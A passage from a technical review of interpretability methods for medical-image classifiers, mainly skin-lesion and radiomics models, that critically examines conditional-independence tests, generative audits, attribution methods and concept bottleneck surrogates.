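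The method, like the transition matrix, does not use the network's output, so even a perfect correlation would show only that the network encodes a radiomic feature. Prinzi and colleagues stress that their explanation does not reduce accuracy, but this is true of any method that leaves the network unchanged.

Prinzi and colleagues also compared three kinds of saliency map on the same network. The maps often differed, and some highlighted the background even when the diagnosis was correct. They take this as evidence that the maps are unreliable, but the network may just as well have responded to the background. Radiomic features could not show this, because the software computes them only inside the outline of the lesion.

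### Whether a radiologist can read a texture statistic

Unlike a single activation, a radiomic feature has an exact definition, so it can be reproduced and compared between studies. Prinzi and colleagues point out, for instance, that other research on breast ultrasound had already singled out energy and run-length non-uniformity. But an exact formula does not make a feature meaningful to a radiologist, who can see that a lesion's margin is irregular but not that its size-zone non-uniformity is 40.

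Filters make this harder. The most influential feature in the tumour model of *Rad-VLSM* (2026) is "wavelet-H glcm Idmn", which measures how similar neighbouring grey levels are after a filter has kept the fine detail and removed coarse variation in brightness. *Radiomics–Foundation Fusion for Interpretable RCC Classification* (2026), on kidney tumours, also ranks texture features highest but warns against treating them as direct stand-ins for what a pathologist would find in the tissue.

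The rankings may not be stable either. According to the review *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026), they depend on correlations between the features, the strength of regularization and the sample, and a feature that helps a model may not matter clinically. The review recommends reporting how often a feature is selected in repeated samples and whether its value stays the same when the scan is repeated.

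Prinzi and colleagues accept that radiologists must learn what each feature means. They suggest adding descriptors, such as the shape of the margin, from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging reports. These would be much easier to understand, but they depend on the judgement of the person who assigns them, and one reason for choosing radiomics was to avoid that dependence.

### Foundation models and hand-defined measurements

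Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images and reused for different tasks. Its activations for an image form an embedding. *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the numbers in a pathology embedding are not defined as measurements of nuclei, cell types or tissue structure. The same question about encoding therefore applies to these larger models.

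*Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) uses ridge regression to fit what amounts to a transition matrix for microscope images of cells. The regression predicts standard cell measurements from each embedding and is scored on a batch of experiments not used for fitting. Embeddings of images with the background removed predicted the measurements better than embeddings of images that included the surroundings. On the usual benchmark, which tests whether repeats of the same experiment get similar embeddings, removing the background did not improve the score and sometimes lowered it. So a model can do well on the benchmark partly because of signals outside the cell. In *Rad-VLSM*, the highest correlations between a single network feature and a single radiomic feature were around 0.52.

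Other studies pass the measurements to a second model. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Discovery and Clinical Validation* (2026), a network selects regions of a tumour, software computes radiomic features there, and SHAP ranks their influence on a classification. The ranking explains the classification from radiomic features but does not explain why the network chose those regions. The kidney tumour model takes both radiomic features and an embedding as inputs. Shuffling one radiomic feature between patients and measuring the loss in performance tests whether the model uses that feature, but does not show what the embedding contributes.

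Ndubuisi (2026), in *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, asks how much an embedding adds to simple measurements. The data are tissue slides from about 285 breast cancer patients, and the task is to predict the activity of four groups of genes in patients whom the regression has not seen. Ndubuisi compared the best of 11 pretrained models with 54 cell-count features, and with tissue composition alone, meaning the shares of carcinoma, connective tissue and dead tissue on the slide. The figures are Spearman correlations between predicted and measured activity:

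| Gene group | Embedding | 54 cell-count features | Tissue composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen-related | 0.487 | 0.438 | 0.207 |
| Cell division | 0.513 | 0.427 | 0.229 |
| Basal | 0.493 | 0.443 | 0.469 |
| Immune | 0.561 | 0.518 | 0.082 |

The embedding performed best in every comparison, though its lead over tissue composition for the basal group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77). Adding composition to the embedding hardly changed the predictions, and Ndubuisi infers that the embedding already contains this information. The cell counts scored 0.043 to 0.085 below the embedding. Similar accuracy does not prove that the embedding encodes cell counts or that its predictions depend on them, since two models can do equally well with different information. But for these tasks a model built on countable features would lose little accuracy, and an analyst could interpret that model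 directly instead of explaining the embedding.

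## Skin lesions: testing whether a classifier uses the dermatologist's checklist

Concept vectors and transition matrices require a network's activations, which the maker of a commercial skin cancer app may not share. An auditor can still submit photographs to the app and record the scores. Dermatologists have a short checklist for such photographs, and software can complete most of it, so the auditor can look for a relation between the checklist and the scores without the activations.

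### The ABCD rule

The checklist is the ABCD rule, which helps doctors tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, or ordinary moles. They apply it to dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of the skin. The rule has four scores:

- Asymmetry (A) is the number of axes, out of two perpendicular ones, across which the lesion is not symmetric.
- Border (B) is the number of segments, out of eight, in which the lesion ends abruptly.
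- Colour (C) is the number of colours present, out of white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black.
- Dermoscopic structures (D) is the number of structures present, out of five kinds such as pigment networks, streaks and globules.

The doctor then calculates a total:

total = 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D

A total above 5.45 suggests melanoma. A lesion that is asymmetric across both axes, with four abrupt segments, four colours and three structures, scores 2.6 + 0.4 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5. A symmetric mole with no abrupt segments, two colours and two structures scores 2.

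### Why a saliency map cannot show symmetry

Symmetry, like the width of a QRS complex, is a relation between separate points, so a saliency map cannot mark it at any single pixel. Let L and R be the total darkness of the left and right halves of an image, and suppose a network's melanoma score is f = (L − R)², a crude measure of asymmetry. The derivative of f with respect to a pixel's darkness is 2(L − R) on the left and −2(L − R) on the right. If L = 50 and R = 30, its absolute value is 40 at every pixel, so the map highlights the whole image evenly. If L = R = 40, the derivative is zero and the map is blank, even though the score is low only because of symmetry.

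Position causes a similar problem. If a map highlights a computer mouse in the lower half of a photograph, the viewer cannot tell whether the network would have recognised it in the upper half. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) examined twelve features of skin images in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. Only one of them, the presence of colourful patches beside the lesion, corresponds to a region that a map could mark.

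Testing a feature by editing the image is hard, because making a symmetric lesion asymmetric also changes its area, the length of its border and probably its average colour. There are many ways to make the edit, and each changes these other features differently. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore designed a test that leaves the images unchanged.

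### From a causal graph to a test

The test starts from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of other variables and independent noise. A graph of the model has an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Supervised learning involves six variables:

- GT, the ground truth, is the distribution of examples for each class.
- TS is the training set, sampled from GT.
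- W is the network's weights, which the training procedure calculates from TS with some randomness.
- X is the feature of interest in a new image.
- X̄ is the set of all features of that image that are independent of X.
- P is the prediction, which the network calculates from W and some features of the image.

The known arrows are GT → TS → W → P, GT → X and GT → X̄ → P. The open question is whether there is also an arrow from X to P.

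To answer it, Reimers and colleagues use Reichenbach's common cause principle. If two variables are statistically dependent, then some variable causes both, and this may be one of the two. If X and P are dependent, there are three possible explanations:

1. P causes X. This is impossible, because the network calculates P only after the image exists.
2. A third variable causes both. In the graph only GT can do this, and looking at one class at a time removes its influence.
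3. X causes P.

If the dependence persists within classes, only the third explanation remains. In symbols, the network uses X if

X ⊥̸ P | GT

where ⊥̸ means "is not independent of" and the bar means "given". The analyst needs only the feature values, the predictions and the true classes. The other features X̄ never have to be listed or measured, and the classifier does not even have to be a neural network.

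If the relations are linear, the analyst can compute a partial correlation by subtracting the class average from each feature value and each prediction, then correlating what is left. Suppose four nevi have the feature values and melanoma scores (1, 0.1), (3, 0.1), (1, 0.3) and (3, 0.3), and four melanomas have (6, 0.7), (8, 0.7), (6, 0.9) and (8, 0.9). Across all eight lesions r² is 0.78, but only because both the feature and the score are higher for melanomas. An analyst could mistake this for strong evidence that the network uses the feature. After the subtraction, the feature values are all 1 or −1 and the scores 0.1 or −0.1, in every combination, so the correlation is zero.

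### Boxes and crosses

Reimers and colleagues first tried the test on a network simple enough to check by eye. They trained it on 10,000 images to distinguish a box from a cross, with a little random noise added to every pixel, and it made no errors on new images. The network has a single filter covering six pixels, followed by a step that keeps the filter's highest response anywhere in the image. It can therefore detect only one small pattern, which can be seen in the filter's weights.

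Seven patterns of this size occur in the box but not in the cross. Any of them would be enough for perfect classification, and all of them correlate almost perfectly with the output:

| Pattern | r² with the output | p-value within classes |
|---|---|---|
| The one the network detects | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| The other six | 0.978 to 0.985 | 0.384 to 0.980 |

Plain correlation hardly distinguishes the patterns, but the conditional test identifies the right one. Within a class, images differ only in their noise, and the network's output varies with the noise in the pixels covered by its own pattern. The example is unusually favourable because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, while measurements of real lesions are seldom independent.

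### Where the argument can fail

The derivation assumes that only the class can cause both X and P. Suppose that large melanomas tend to be less symmetric than small ones, and that a network responds to size alone. Size is not independent of asymmetry, so it does not belong to X̄, and the graph has no other place for it. Size is then a confounder within the class, so comparing melanomas only with melanomas does not remove its influence. With enough images, asymmetry passes the test even though the network ignores it.

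In the 2021 paper, Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful features are not independent, and that the analyst has to decide what information a feature should include. For instance, the length of a lesion's border also contains information about its area. The analyst could condition on size as well as diagnosis, but this controls only for confounders that someone has thought of and measured. A positive result therefore means that the network uses the feature or something that accompanies it among lesions with the same diagnosis. This is stronger evidence than a plain correlation or an accurate probe, but it doesn't prove that the network uses the feature itself.

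A negative result is even weaker evidence. Reichenbach's principle lets us infer causation from dependence, but finding no dependence doesn't rule out causation. The test may have had too few images to detect the dependence. In a linear test on 150 images, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 images, 0.026 is enough even at the 1% level, although such a correlation explains less than a thousandth of the variance. Whether the test finds that a network uses a feature can therefore depend on the number of images.

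The test can also miss the features that matter most to doctors. If every melanoma had a certain sign and no nevus did, the sign would not vary within either class, so the test could not detect that the network used it, even if the network used nothing else.

### Sparrows, household objects and the first skin lesions

The sparrow experiment has both of these weaknesses. Reimers and colleagues examined a network that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. Birdwatchers look for the white-throated sparrow's yellow lores (small patches between the eye and the bill) and white throat. Reimers and colleagues tested the area and hue of each marking, and none of the four features was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.33 and 0.45. This did not surprise them, because other research had shown that networks often rely on patterns people cannot interpret.

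But there were only 120 photographs of the two species combined. The markings vary only among the white-throated sparrows, perhaps 60 birds, and with 60 images a linear test would detect a true correlation of 0.2 about one time in three. The variation was also in the markings' visible size and shade, which depend on the bird's pose and the light. Species determines whether a bird has yellow lores, so the experiment could not show whether the network uses their presence.

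A larger experiment used everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. The network was trained on randomly mirrored images, which should make left and right irrelevant, and horizontal position mattered for only 10 classes. Vertical position mattered for 51. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the network's recognition of objects depends on their position. The network may also respond to something that varies with height, such as size, because objects higher in a photograph are often farther away and look smaller. The area of the object mattered for 73 classes. Two of the seven classes for which the test found no effect of area, toasters and hairdryers, appeared in fewer than 75 images each, compared with an average of 1,267. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network recognises these objects from their surroundings, but the test may have had too little data to detect an effect.

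The skin lesion test used a prize-winning classifier that gives one score for melanoma and another for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth that can resemble it. The feature tested was the number of perpendicular axes across which the lesion's outline is symmetric. The p-value was 0.632 for melanoma and 0.022 for seborrheic keratosis. With a threshold of 0.05, this means the classifier uses symmetry to recognise seborrheic keratosis but not melanoma, even though dermatologists consider symmetry important for diagnosing melanoma. The images came from the validation set of a 2017 skin lesion competition, which has only 150 images.

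### Twenty-three classifier outputs

The 2021 study repeated the test on a much larger scale and got the opposite result for symmetry. It covered two designs that had done well in competitions. Reimers and colleagues used the first design, the one tested in 2020, to train networks with three different architectures to recognise melanoma and three to recognise seborrheic keratosis. Each network scores many altered copies of a photograph, and combining these scores in different ways gave nine classifiers for melanoma and six for seborrheic keratosis. The second design is an ensemble of five networks with outputs for eight diagnoses. The study measured most features on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images.

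Since no single dependence test suits all data, they used three, each at the 1% level:

- Partial correlation detects only linear relations.
- A second test checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other.
- The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) looks for correlation after a transformation that also captures nonlinear relations. It is slow, so they ran it on a random 1,000 images.

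A feature counts as used if at least two of the three tests are positive. The table shows how many classifiers used each feature. The first four rows are the ABCD features, and the others are possible sources of bias.

| Feature | Melanoma (9) | Seborrheic keratosis (6) | Eight-diagnosis ensemble (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
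| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Colourful patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

(For dermoscopic structures, the paper's text counts one melanoma classifier and four for seborrheic keratosis, which does not match its own list of test results.)

The small validation set may explain why the 2020 study missed asymmetry in melanoma, but not why it found a positive result for seborrheic keratosis, which a larger sample should have confirmed. That result may have been chance, since its p-value of 0.022 would not have passed the later study's stricter 1% threshold. The melanoma result held for all nine classifiers, but they come from only three architectures, so it is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be.

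Two of the ABCD features differ from what a dermatologist would score. One is the border, for which the software calculates 4π × area / perimeter². This is 1 for a circle and about 0.79 for a square, so it measures how compact the outline is, whereas a dermatologist following the rule scores how abruptly the lesion ends. The classifiers' use of this "border" feature is therefore only weak evidence that they use the B of the ABCD rule.

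A colour counts as present if a single pixel falls within its range. The ranges for red and light brown overlap, so one pixel can add two colours to the score. Reimers and colleagues suggest that networks may have a built-in bias towards shape over colour, but a noisy measurement would also make colour look unimportant.

The bias variables need similar care. The networks aren't given the patient's age, but they may be able to estimate it from signs such as body hair. If the test for a melanoma classifier conditions only on whether the lesion is a melanoma, the other class contains everything from moles to seborrheic keratoses. Seborrheic keratoses are more common in older people, so a network that responds to their appearance would seem to use age. The colourful patches come from a study of moles in children, and every image with a patch shows a benign mole. Networks could have learned to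 treat the patches as a sign that a lesion is benign, or they could have learned other peculiarities of that study's images.

### Features that should fail, and tests that disagree

To check the method, Reimers and colleagues also tested four features that should be nearly useless. These were the angle of the lesion in the image, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's position in the archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigns to the lesion's outline. They report positive majorities in only two of 92 cases. Their table contains a third, for random symmetry and vascular lesions, but the rate is still low.

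Both reported cases concern an image's position in the archive, which the network is not given. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, and a network can distinguish sources by their cameras or lighting. The archive number is then related to the prediction within a class without causing it, as would be expected of a within-class confounder. The ensemble had also been trained on HAM10000, so this test did not use new images.

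The majority vote hides large differences between the tests. HSIC alone was positive in 12 of the 92 cases, where chance would produce about one at the 1% level. For dermoscopic structures, HSIC was positive for 20 of the 23 classifiers, and partial correlation for only four. Reimers and colleagues infer that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without favouring any particular diagnosis. This is plausible, but HSIC may also be prone to false positives, given its record on the useless features. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) reports that existing tests often give too many false positives because they do not fully remove the influence of confounders, and that they can miss real nonlinear relations.

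Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, ran the 2020 method on networks they had biased themselves. One network learned to tell cats from dogs using only dark cats and light dogs. It was right 94% of the time on similar test images but only 46% on light cats and dark dogs, which shows that it relied on fur colour. A second network had the opposite bias, and a third was trained on the full mixture.

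Partial correlation and a nearest-neighbour test found that all three networks used fur colour. A conditional version of HSIC found that none did, so it missed the two networks that certainly relied on it. The majority vote is correct for those two, but it gives the same result for the third network, which was about 90% accurate whatever the fur colour. A yes-or-no test cannot distinguish a slight influence from one that overrides the animal's shape.

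### Decodable but apparently unused

A different line of evidence comes from Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*. They made versions of skin images that keep only some of the information. Scrambling all the pixels keeps the colours but destroys shape and texture. A black-and-white outline keeps only the shape, and scrambled patches of a sketch-like version keep mainly the texture. They then compared three kinds of network on each version:

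1. a network trained on ordinary images and left unchanged
2. the same network with only its last layer retrained on the altered images
3. a network trained entirely on the altered images.

The unchanged network did poorly on the altered images. Retraining the last layer brought some results close to those of the third network. In the smaller of two image collections, colour was the only single feature for which this worked. In the larger one, where the task was to tell melanomas from nevi, it worked reasonably well for colour, shape and texture. The earlier layers therefore still pass on useful information about each feature separately. According to the abstract, the features are represented in the network "but not used for classification".

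The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. Suppose a network reports melanoma only if texture and colour both look suspicious. It would never report melanoma in an image without colour, but it would still use texture in every ordinary image. The unchanged network's failure shows either that it cannot decide from one feature alone or that it performs poorly on images unlike those in its training. The paper's discussion is more careful, stating that the classifier does not necessarily use the features independently.

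Colour was also the most informative of the three features on its own. This fits poorly with the 2021 finding that most classifiers do not use colour, and adds to the suspicion that counting colours by single pixels was too crude.

### Letting dermatologists name the changes

With an intervention, researchers change the image and record how the classifier's score responds, so they don't need to find the right comparison group. Deciding what to change is difficult. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used a generative model to determine the changes and asked dermatologists to describe the result. The study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

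They audited five classifiers: two phone apps called Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two academic systems called DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and a reduced version of a competition winner. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train a generator for each classifier. It receives a photograph and a target from 0 to 9, and returns an altered photograph whose malignancy score should be close to target/10 + 0.05. The altered image must look real, and the generator must be able to turn it back into something close to the original.
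2. Produce a benign and a malignant version of the same photograph. Discard the pair if the classifier does not put them on opposite sides of its threshold, or if either has visible artefacts.
3. Show the pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who do not know which version is which. They record every difference they notice, at first in their own words and later mostly from a list built from those words.
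4. Count how often each difference appears, and in which version.

Unlike the dependence test, the first step requires the classifier's weights, because training the generator uses gradients computed through the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues extracted the phone apps' networks from their installation files.

An earlier version of the technique was itself prone to confounding because it trained the generator to imitate real images with the target score. If images with high scores often contained more hair, the generator might add hair even if hair didn't affect the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues changed the training so that the generated images only have to resemble real photographs in general. The generator therefore changes an image mainly to shift the classifier's score.

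The dermatologists examined versions of 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs. For every classifier, the most frequent difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which appeared in most pairs. Darker pigmentation usually shifted the score towards malignant, as a dermatologist would expect, except when ModelDerm classified dermoscopic images, which its training had not included. The number of colours also mattered, and the competition model responded to a blue-white veil, a known sign of melanoma.

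The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. Benign versions of dermoscopic images usually had more hair, while brown spots shifted some classifiers' predictions towards benign and others' towards malignant. Malignant versions had darker surrounding skin, most often for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may have mixed up skin tone and lighting, so DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which was responsible. Either would be worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

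Free descriptions have an advantage over the ABCD rule because they can reveal features that no one had put on a checklist, such as a pinker background. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the effect of pinkness by shifting the colour of all 20,260 images in the dermoscopic collection and recording the change in each classifier's score. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign and Scanoma rated them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score.

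Most attributes were not checked this way, because there is no reliable method for adding a feature such as an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. A pair of images usually differs in several ways, and the counts do not measure how much each difference contributed. The counts also depend on which features the generator can easily change and which changes doctors notice. Darkening a lesion is probably easier than redrawing its outline, so the method may understate the importance of asymmetry.

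### Changing one property in steps

Penzel and Denzler start from a property that the analyst chooses, and change it gradually in a single image. For cats and dogs, they gave an image-editing model an instruction such as "change the fur color to black" and increased the strength of the edit in small steps. At each step they recorded the network's output. Their score is the average size of the change per step:

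E[|∇ₓF|] ≈ (1/n) · Σ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

where F is the network's output, Iₓ is the image with property value x, and n is the number of steps. They estimate each gradient from neighbouring steps.

The intermediate steps matter because an effect can reverse. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a person is old as 0.2 with brown hair, 0.6 with grey hair and 0.2 with white hair, which a young person could have dyed. Comparing only the first and last images suggests that hair colour has no effect, but the estimated gradients are 0.4, 0 and −0.4, which give a score of about 0.27.

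For skin lesions, Penzel and Denzler returned to the colourful patches. They trained four kinds of network, each once on data in which half the nevi had patches and once on data without patches. They then took ten melanoma images that had no patches, blended five different patches into each, and gradually made the patches more visible. The lesion and everything else in the original image stayed the same.

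| Network | Trained without patches | Trained with patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

All four networks responded far more strongly to the patches if the patches had appeared next to nevi in their training images. In the first three, the average prediction changed from melanoma to harmless. In the fourth, a vision transformer, the average prediction became less confident but was still melanoma. The result makes it much more likely that the networks in the 2021 study, though different from these, also responded to the patches themselves and not just to other signs that an image came from the same source.

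Interpreting the score requires looking at the output curve as well. For one dog whose fur gradually darkened, the network trained on mixed data scored 0.0099 and the two biased ones scored nearly the same, 0.0109 and 0.0110, but only the biased networks changed their predictions. Penzel and Denzler also test significance by shuffling the order of the steps 10,000 times. The test shows whether the output changes in an orderly way, but not whether the change is large. For one network, darkening the background had a statistically significant effect even though the score was only 0.00006.

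A feature may also affect the prediction for one image but not for another. In a test on portraits, grey hair had little influence on the predicted age group of one young woman, possibly because her visible make-up was a stronger sign of youth. A network's reliance on a feature can change during training too. *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) studied this with the dependence test. By gradually editing a portrait, Penzel and Denzler found that one network's response to hair colour rose and fell sharply between rounds of training, although the network classified the original portrait correctly after every round.

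The results are reliable only if each edit changes just the intended feature. When Penzel and Denzler asked the editing model to darken the background behind a cat or dog, it sometimes changed the animal instead, and in one case replaced it. They switched to a simple filter that darkens the edges of the image, but this could also affect the animal. They consider human inspection of the edited images necessary. This is easy for a patch beside a lesion, but to check an edit to the lesion's symmetry, a dermatologist would have to confirm that its size, colours and border had stayed the same, which is almost impossible when the outline changes.

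## Surrogate models fitted to expert features: what they add and what they lose

Stieler, Rabe and Bauer (2021), in *Towards domain-specific explainable AI*, alter an image of a skin lesion many times and record the network's output, as LIME does. They change properties from the ABCD rule, such as the lesion's edge and colour, instead of greying out patches of pixels, so the explanation is in terms a dermatologist already uses. Symmetry is harder to alter than edge or colour, because it is hard to edit without changing anything else.

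### Altering a lesion's edge and colour

Stieler and colleagues trained a small image network, MobileNet, to tell moles from melanomas in HAM10000. It recognised 144 of the 216 melanomas in the test set. Their software changes an image along four dimensions, each with a strength from −1 to 1:

- Border: negative values draw a sharp line around the lesion in the colour of its surroundings, and positive values blur the edge.
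- Colour: negative values make the lesion more uniform, and positive values add semi-transparent patches in plausible shades of brown.
- Rotation and shift: these turn or move the whole image, which should not affect the diagnosis.

Positive values for border and colour are supposed to make the lesion look more like a melanoma. For the border, this contradicts the ABCD rule, which gives points for an abrupt edge rather than a blurred one. Asymmetry and dermoscopic structures are left for future work.

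The software produces 50 altered images in each direction. LIME would then fit a weighted linear model such as

g = w₀ + w₁ · border + w₂ · colour

but Stieler and colleagues report no fitted model. They vary one dimension at a time, plot the score against the strength of the change and interpret the curves directly. For one melanoma, the score fell as the colour became more uniform. In their example of an explanation, a doctor who disagrees with the classifier learns that it would be less confident if the lesion's colour were more even. The doctor might then notice an irregularity that appears in the photograph but not on the skin.

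The curves also show effects that a linear surrogate would miss. For one correctly classified mole, the score fell whether the border became blurrier or sharper. If it had fallen from 0.97 to 0.57 in both directions, the best straight line would be flat, and the surrogate g would give the border zero weight.

The network may respond to the artificial look of an edited image rather than to the feature. Rotating and shifting the images helps to gauge this problem. Shifting the melanoma image lowered its average score by 0.065, and two misclassified images responded erratically to both rotation and shift, so a colour effect of similar size would be weak evidence that the network relies on colour. The study covers only four images, selected partly because at least one edit changed the predicted class.

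### When there is no way back to the image

Stieler and colleagues had to write a separate image edit for each property. For many expert features, nobody knows how to write such an edit, which is a problem for SHAP as well as LIME. SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value, the average change in the output when that feature's value becomes known, over all orders of revealing the features. Computing this requires the network's output for combinations of feature values, some taken from the image being explained and the rest from other images. If the features are properties such as "smiling", a combination is only a list of properties, which would have to be turned into an image before the network could process it.

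Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, estimate the missing outputs. They need only a one-way function h that turns an image into interpretable features, such as a second network that recognises them. Their eight phases amount to four steps:

1. Create reference images by mixing parts of the image under study with parts of background images. Record each one's features h(z) and the network's output f(z).
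2. Form combinations of interpretable features, with some values from the image under study and the others from background images.
3. Estimate the network's output for each combination u from the reference images.
4. Average the estimates for each subset of features taken from the image, and fit a weighted linear model to these averages. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The estimate in step 3 is a weighted average:

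f̂(u) = Σ wᵢ · f(zᵢ), with wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how close the features of reference image zᵢ are to u. As printed, this formula hardly favours similar images, because the closest can have at most e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the most distant. If one of 200 images matches u exactly and the others are very different, the match has a weight of only 1.3%. The estimates then all lie close to the overall average, which makes the attributions too small.

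Correlated features can lead to wrong attributions even with better weights. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a face has lipstick and 0 otherwise, and every reference image has either both lipstick and heavy makeup or neither. A face with only one of these features is equally far from both kinds of image, so its estimated output is 0.5. For a face with both, each feature then gets an attribution of 0.5, although the correct values are 1 for lipstick and 0 for heavy makeup.

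Bitton and colleagues' main test could not reveal either problem. They simulated a simple classifier with eight inputs and used its principal components as the interpretable features. Because this transformation is reversible, they could compute the correct attributions with ordinary SHAP. With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity between their method's attributions and the correct ones was 0.93. But cosine similarity ignores the size of the attributions, and principal components are uncorrelated by construction.

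They also explained a network that predicts whether people in celebrity photographs count as attractive. Heavy makeup raised the prediction and being male lowered it, matching the correlations between labels in the dataset. This match is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that ignored the network and reported only those correlations would produce it too. The ranking of features also depended on the number of background images. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important feature with 50 background images but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

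### Surrogates with a layer of concepts

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a surrogate that includes a decoder. An extractor turns the image into a few numbers, which serve as concepts, and the decoder can rebuild the image from them. For each network under study, a mask selects the relevant concepts, and a small decision tree predicts the network's output from these. Training penalises poor reconstruction, complexity, and differences between the tree's predictions and the network's output.

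The test images each show three handwritten digits, all of them 0, 1 or 5. Pan and colleagues present these accuracies as fidelity:

| Network's task | Concepts | Tree nodes | Accuracy | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Last two digits equal | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

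The decoder generates new images for the extra training, and the network labels them. Even so, the surrogate for the sum fails on more than a quarter of the images, and few people would find a tree with 27 nodes easy to read. The system also discovers the concepts itself instead of using expert features, and a person names each one by varying it and looking at the decoded images. That works for digits, but a dermatologist might be unable to name what changes in a lesion.

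Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from named concepts. For skin lesions they use eight, including blue-whitish veils and pigment networks. They compute a CAV cᵢ for each concept from 50 pairs of images, and project the activations onto it:

concept score = (a(x) · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖²

A sparse linear model then predicts the class from these scores. A hybrid version adds a second linear model, the residual, which takes all the activations as input and corrects the first model's prediction. The table reports AUROC for the skin results, which is the probability that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one, and accuracy for the others.

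| Data | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC skin images | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| 200 bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that a model using eight concepts matches the original on both skin collections, but their concept model is 0.085 worse on ISIC. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also notes that, without the residual, such models often perform much worse than standard networks. One possible reason is that ordinary networks encode the concepts imperfectly. In one comparison from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), linear probes on an ordinary network reached an average correlation of 0.72 with the true concepts, compared with 0.84 for a model trained to predict them.

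The residual restores accuracy, but *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that the model then no longer relies only on its concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual changes the prediction only when the concept model is wrong, so in those cases the correct answer comes from the part of the model that has no named concepts.

The linear model is not strictly a surrogate, because it learns from the true diagnoses rather than the network's outputs, and the table compares accuracy rather than fidelity to the network. The large weights for blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks in malignant lesions fit medical knowledge, but they describe the last step of the new model, not that of the original network.

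People gain a model they can correct. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on photographs containing a misleading object, such as a cat in every picture of a keyboard. Thirty volunteers looked at the ten most influential concepts for the affected class and deleted those that seemed irrelevant, which took about 34 seconds per model. Average accuracy on photographs without the misleading object rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while retraining on such photographs gave 82.4%.

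### Good accuracy from meaningless concepts

A surrogate model can be highly accurate even if the concept scores do not mean what their names suggest. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and its output is a₁. An analyst labels a₁ + a₂ "veil" and a₁ − a₂ "streaks", although neither score has anything to do with veils or streaks. A linear model can still recover the output exactly as half of "veil" plus half of "streaks".

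Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same effect in real networks. On CIFAR-100, random directions gave about the same accuracy as an equal number of named concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues also prove that if the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random directions are generally enough to reconstruct the activations and therefore the original prediction.

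They therefore also tested the concept scores with a fixed rule. In the Elements images of simple shapes, a class is defined by properties such as "red", "striped" and "square", so the correct rule from concepts to classes is known. A learned classifier can compensate for bad concept scores, but the fixed rule cannot:

| Source of the concept labels | Learned classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
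| Correct labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from an object detector | 100% | 4% |

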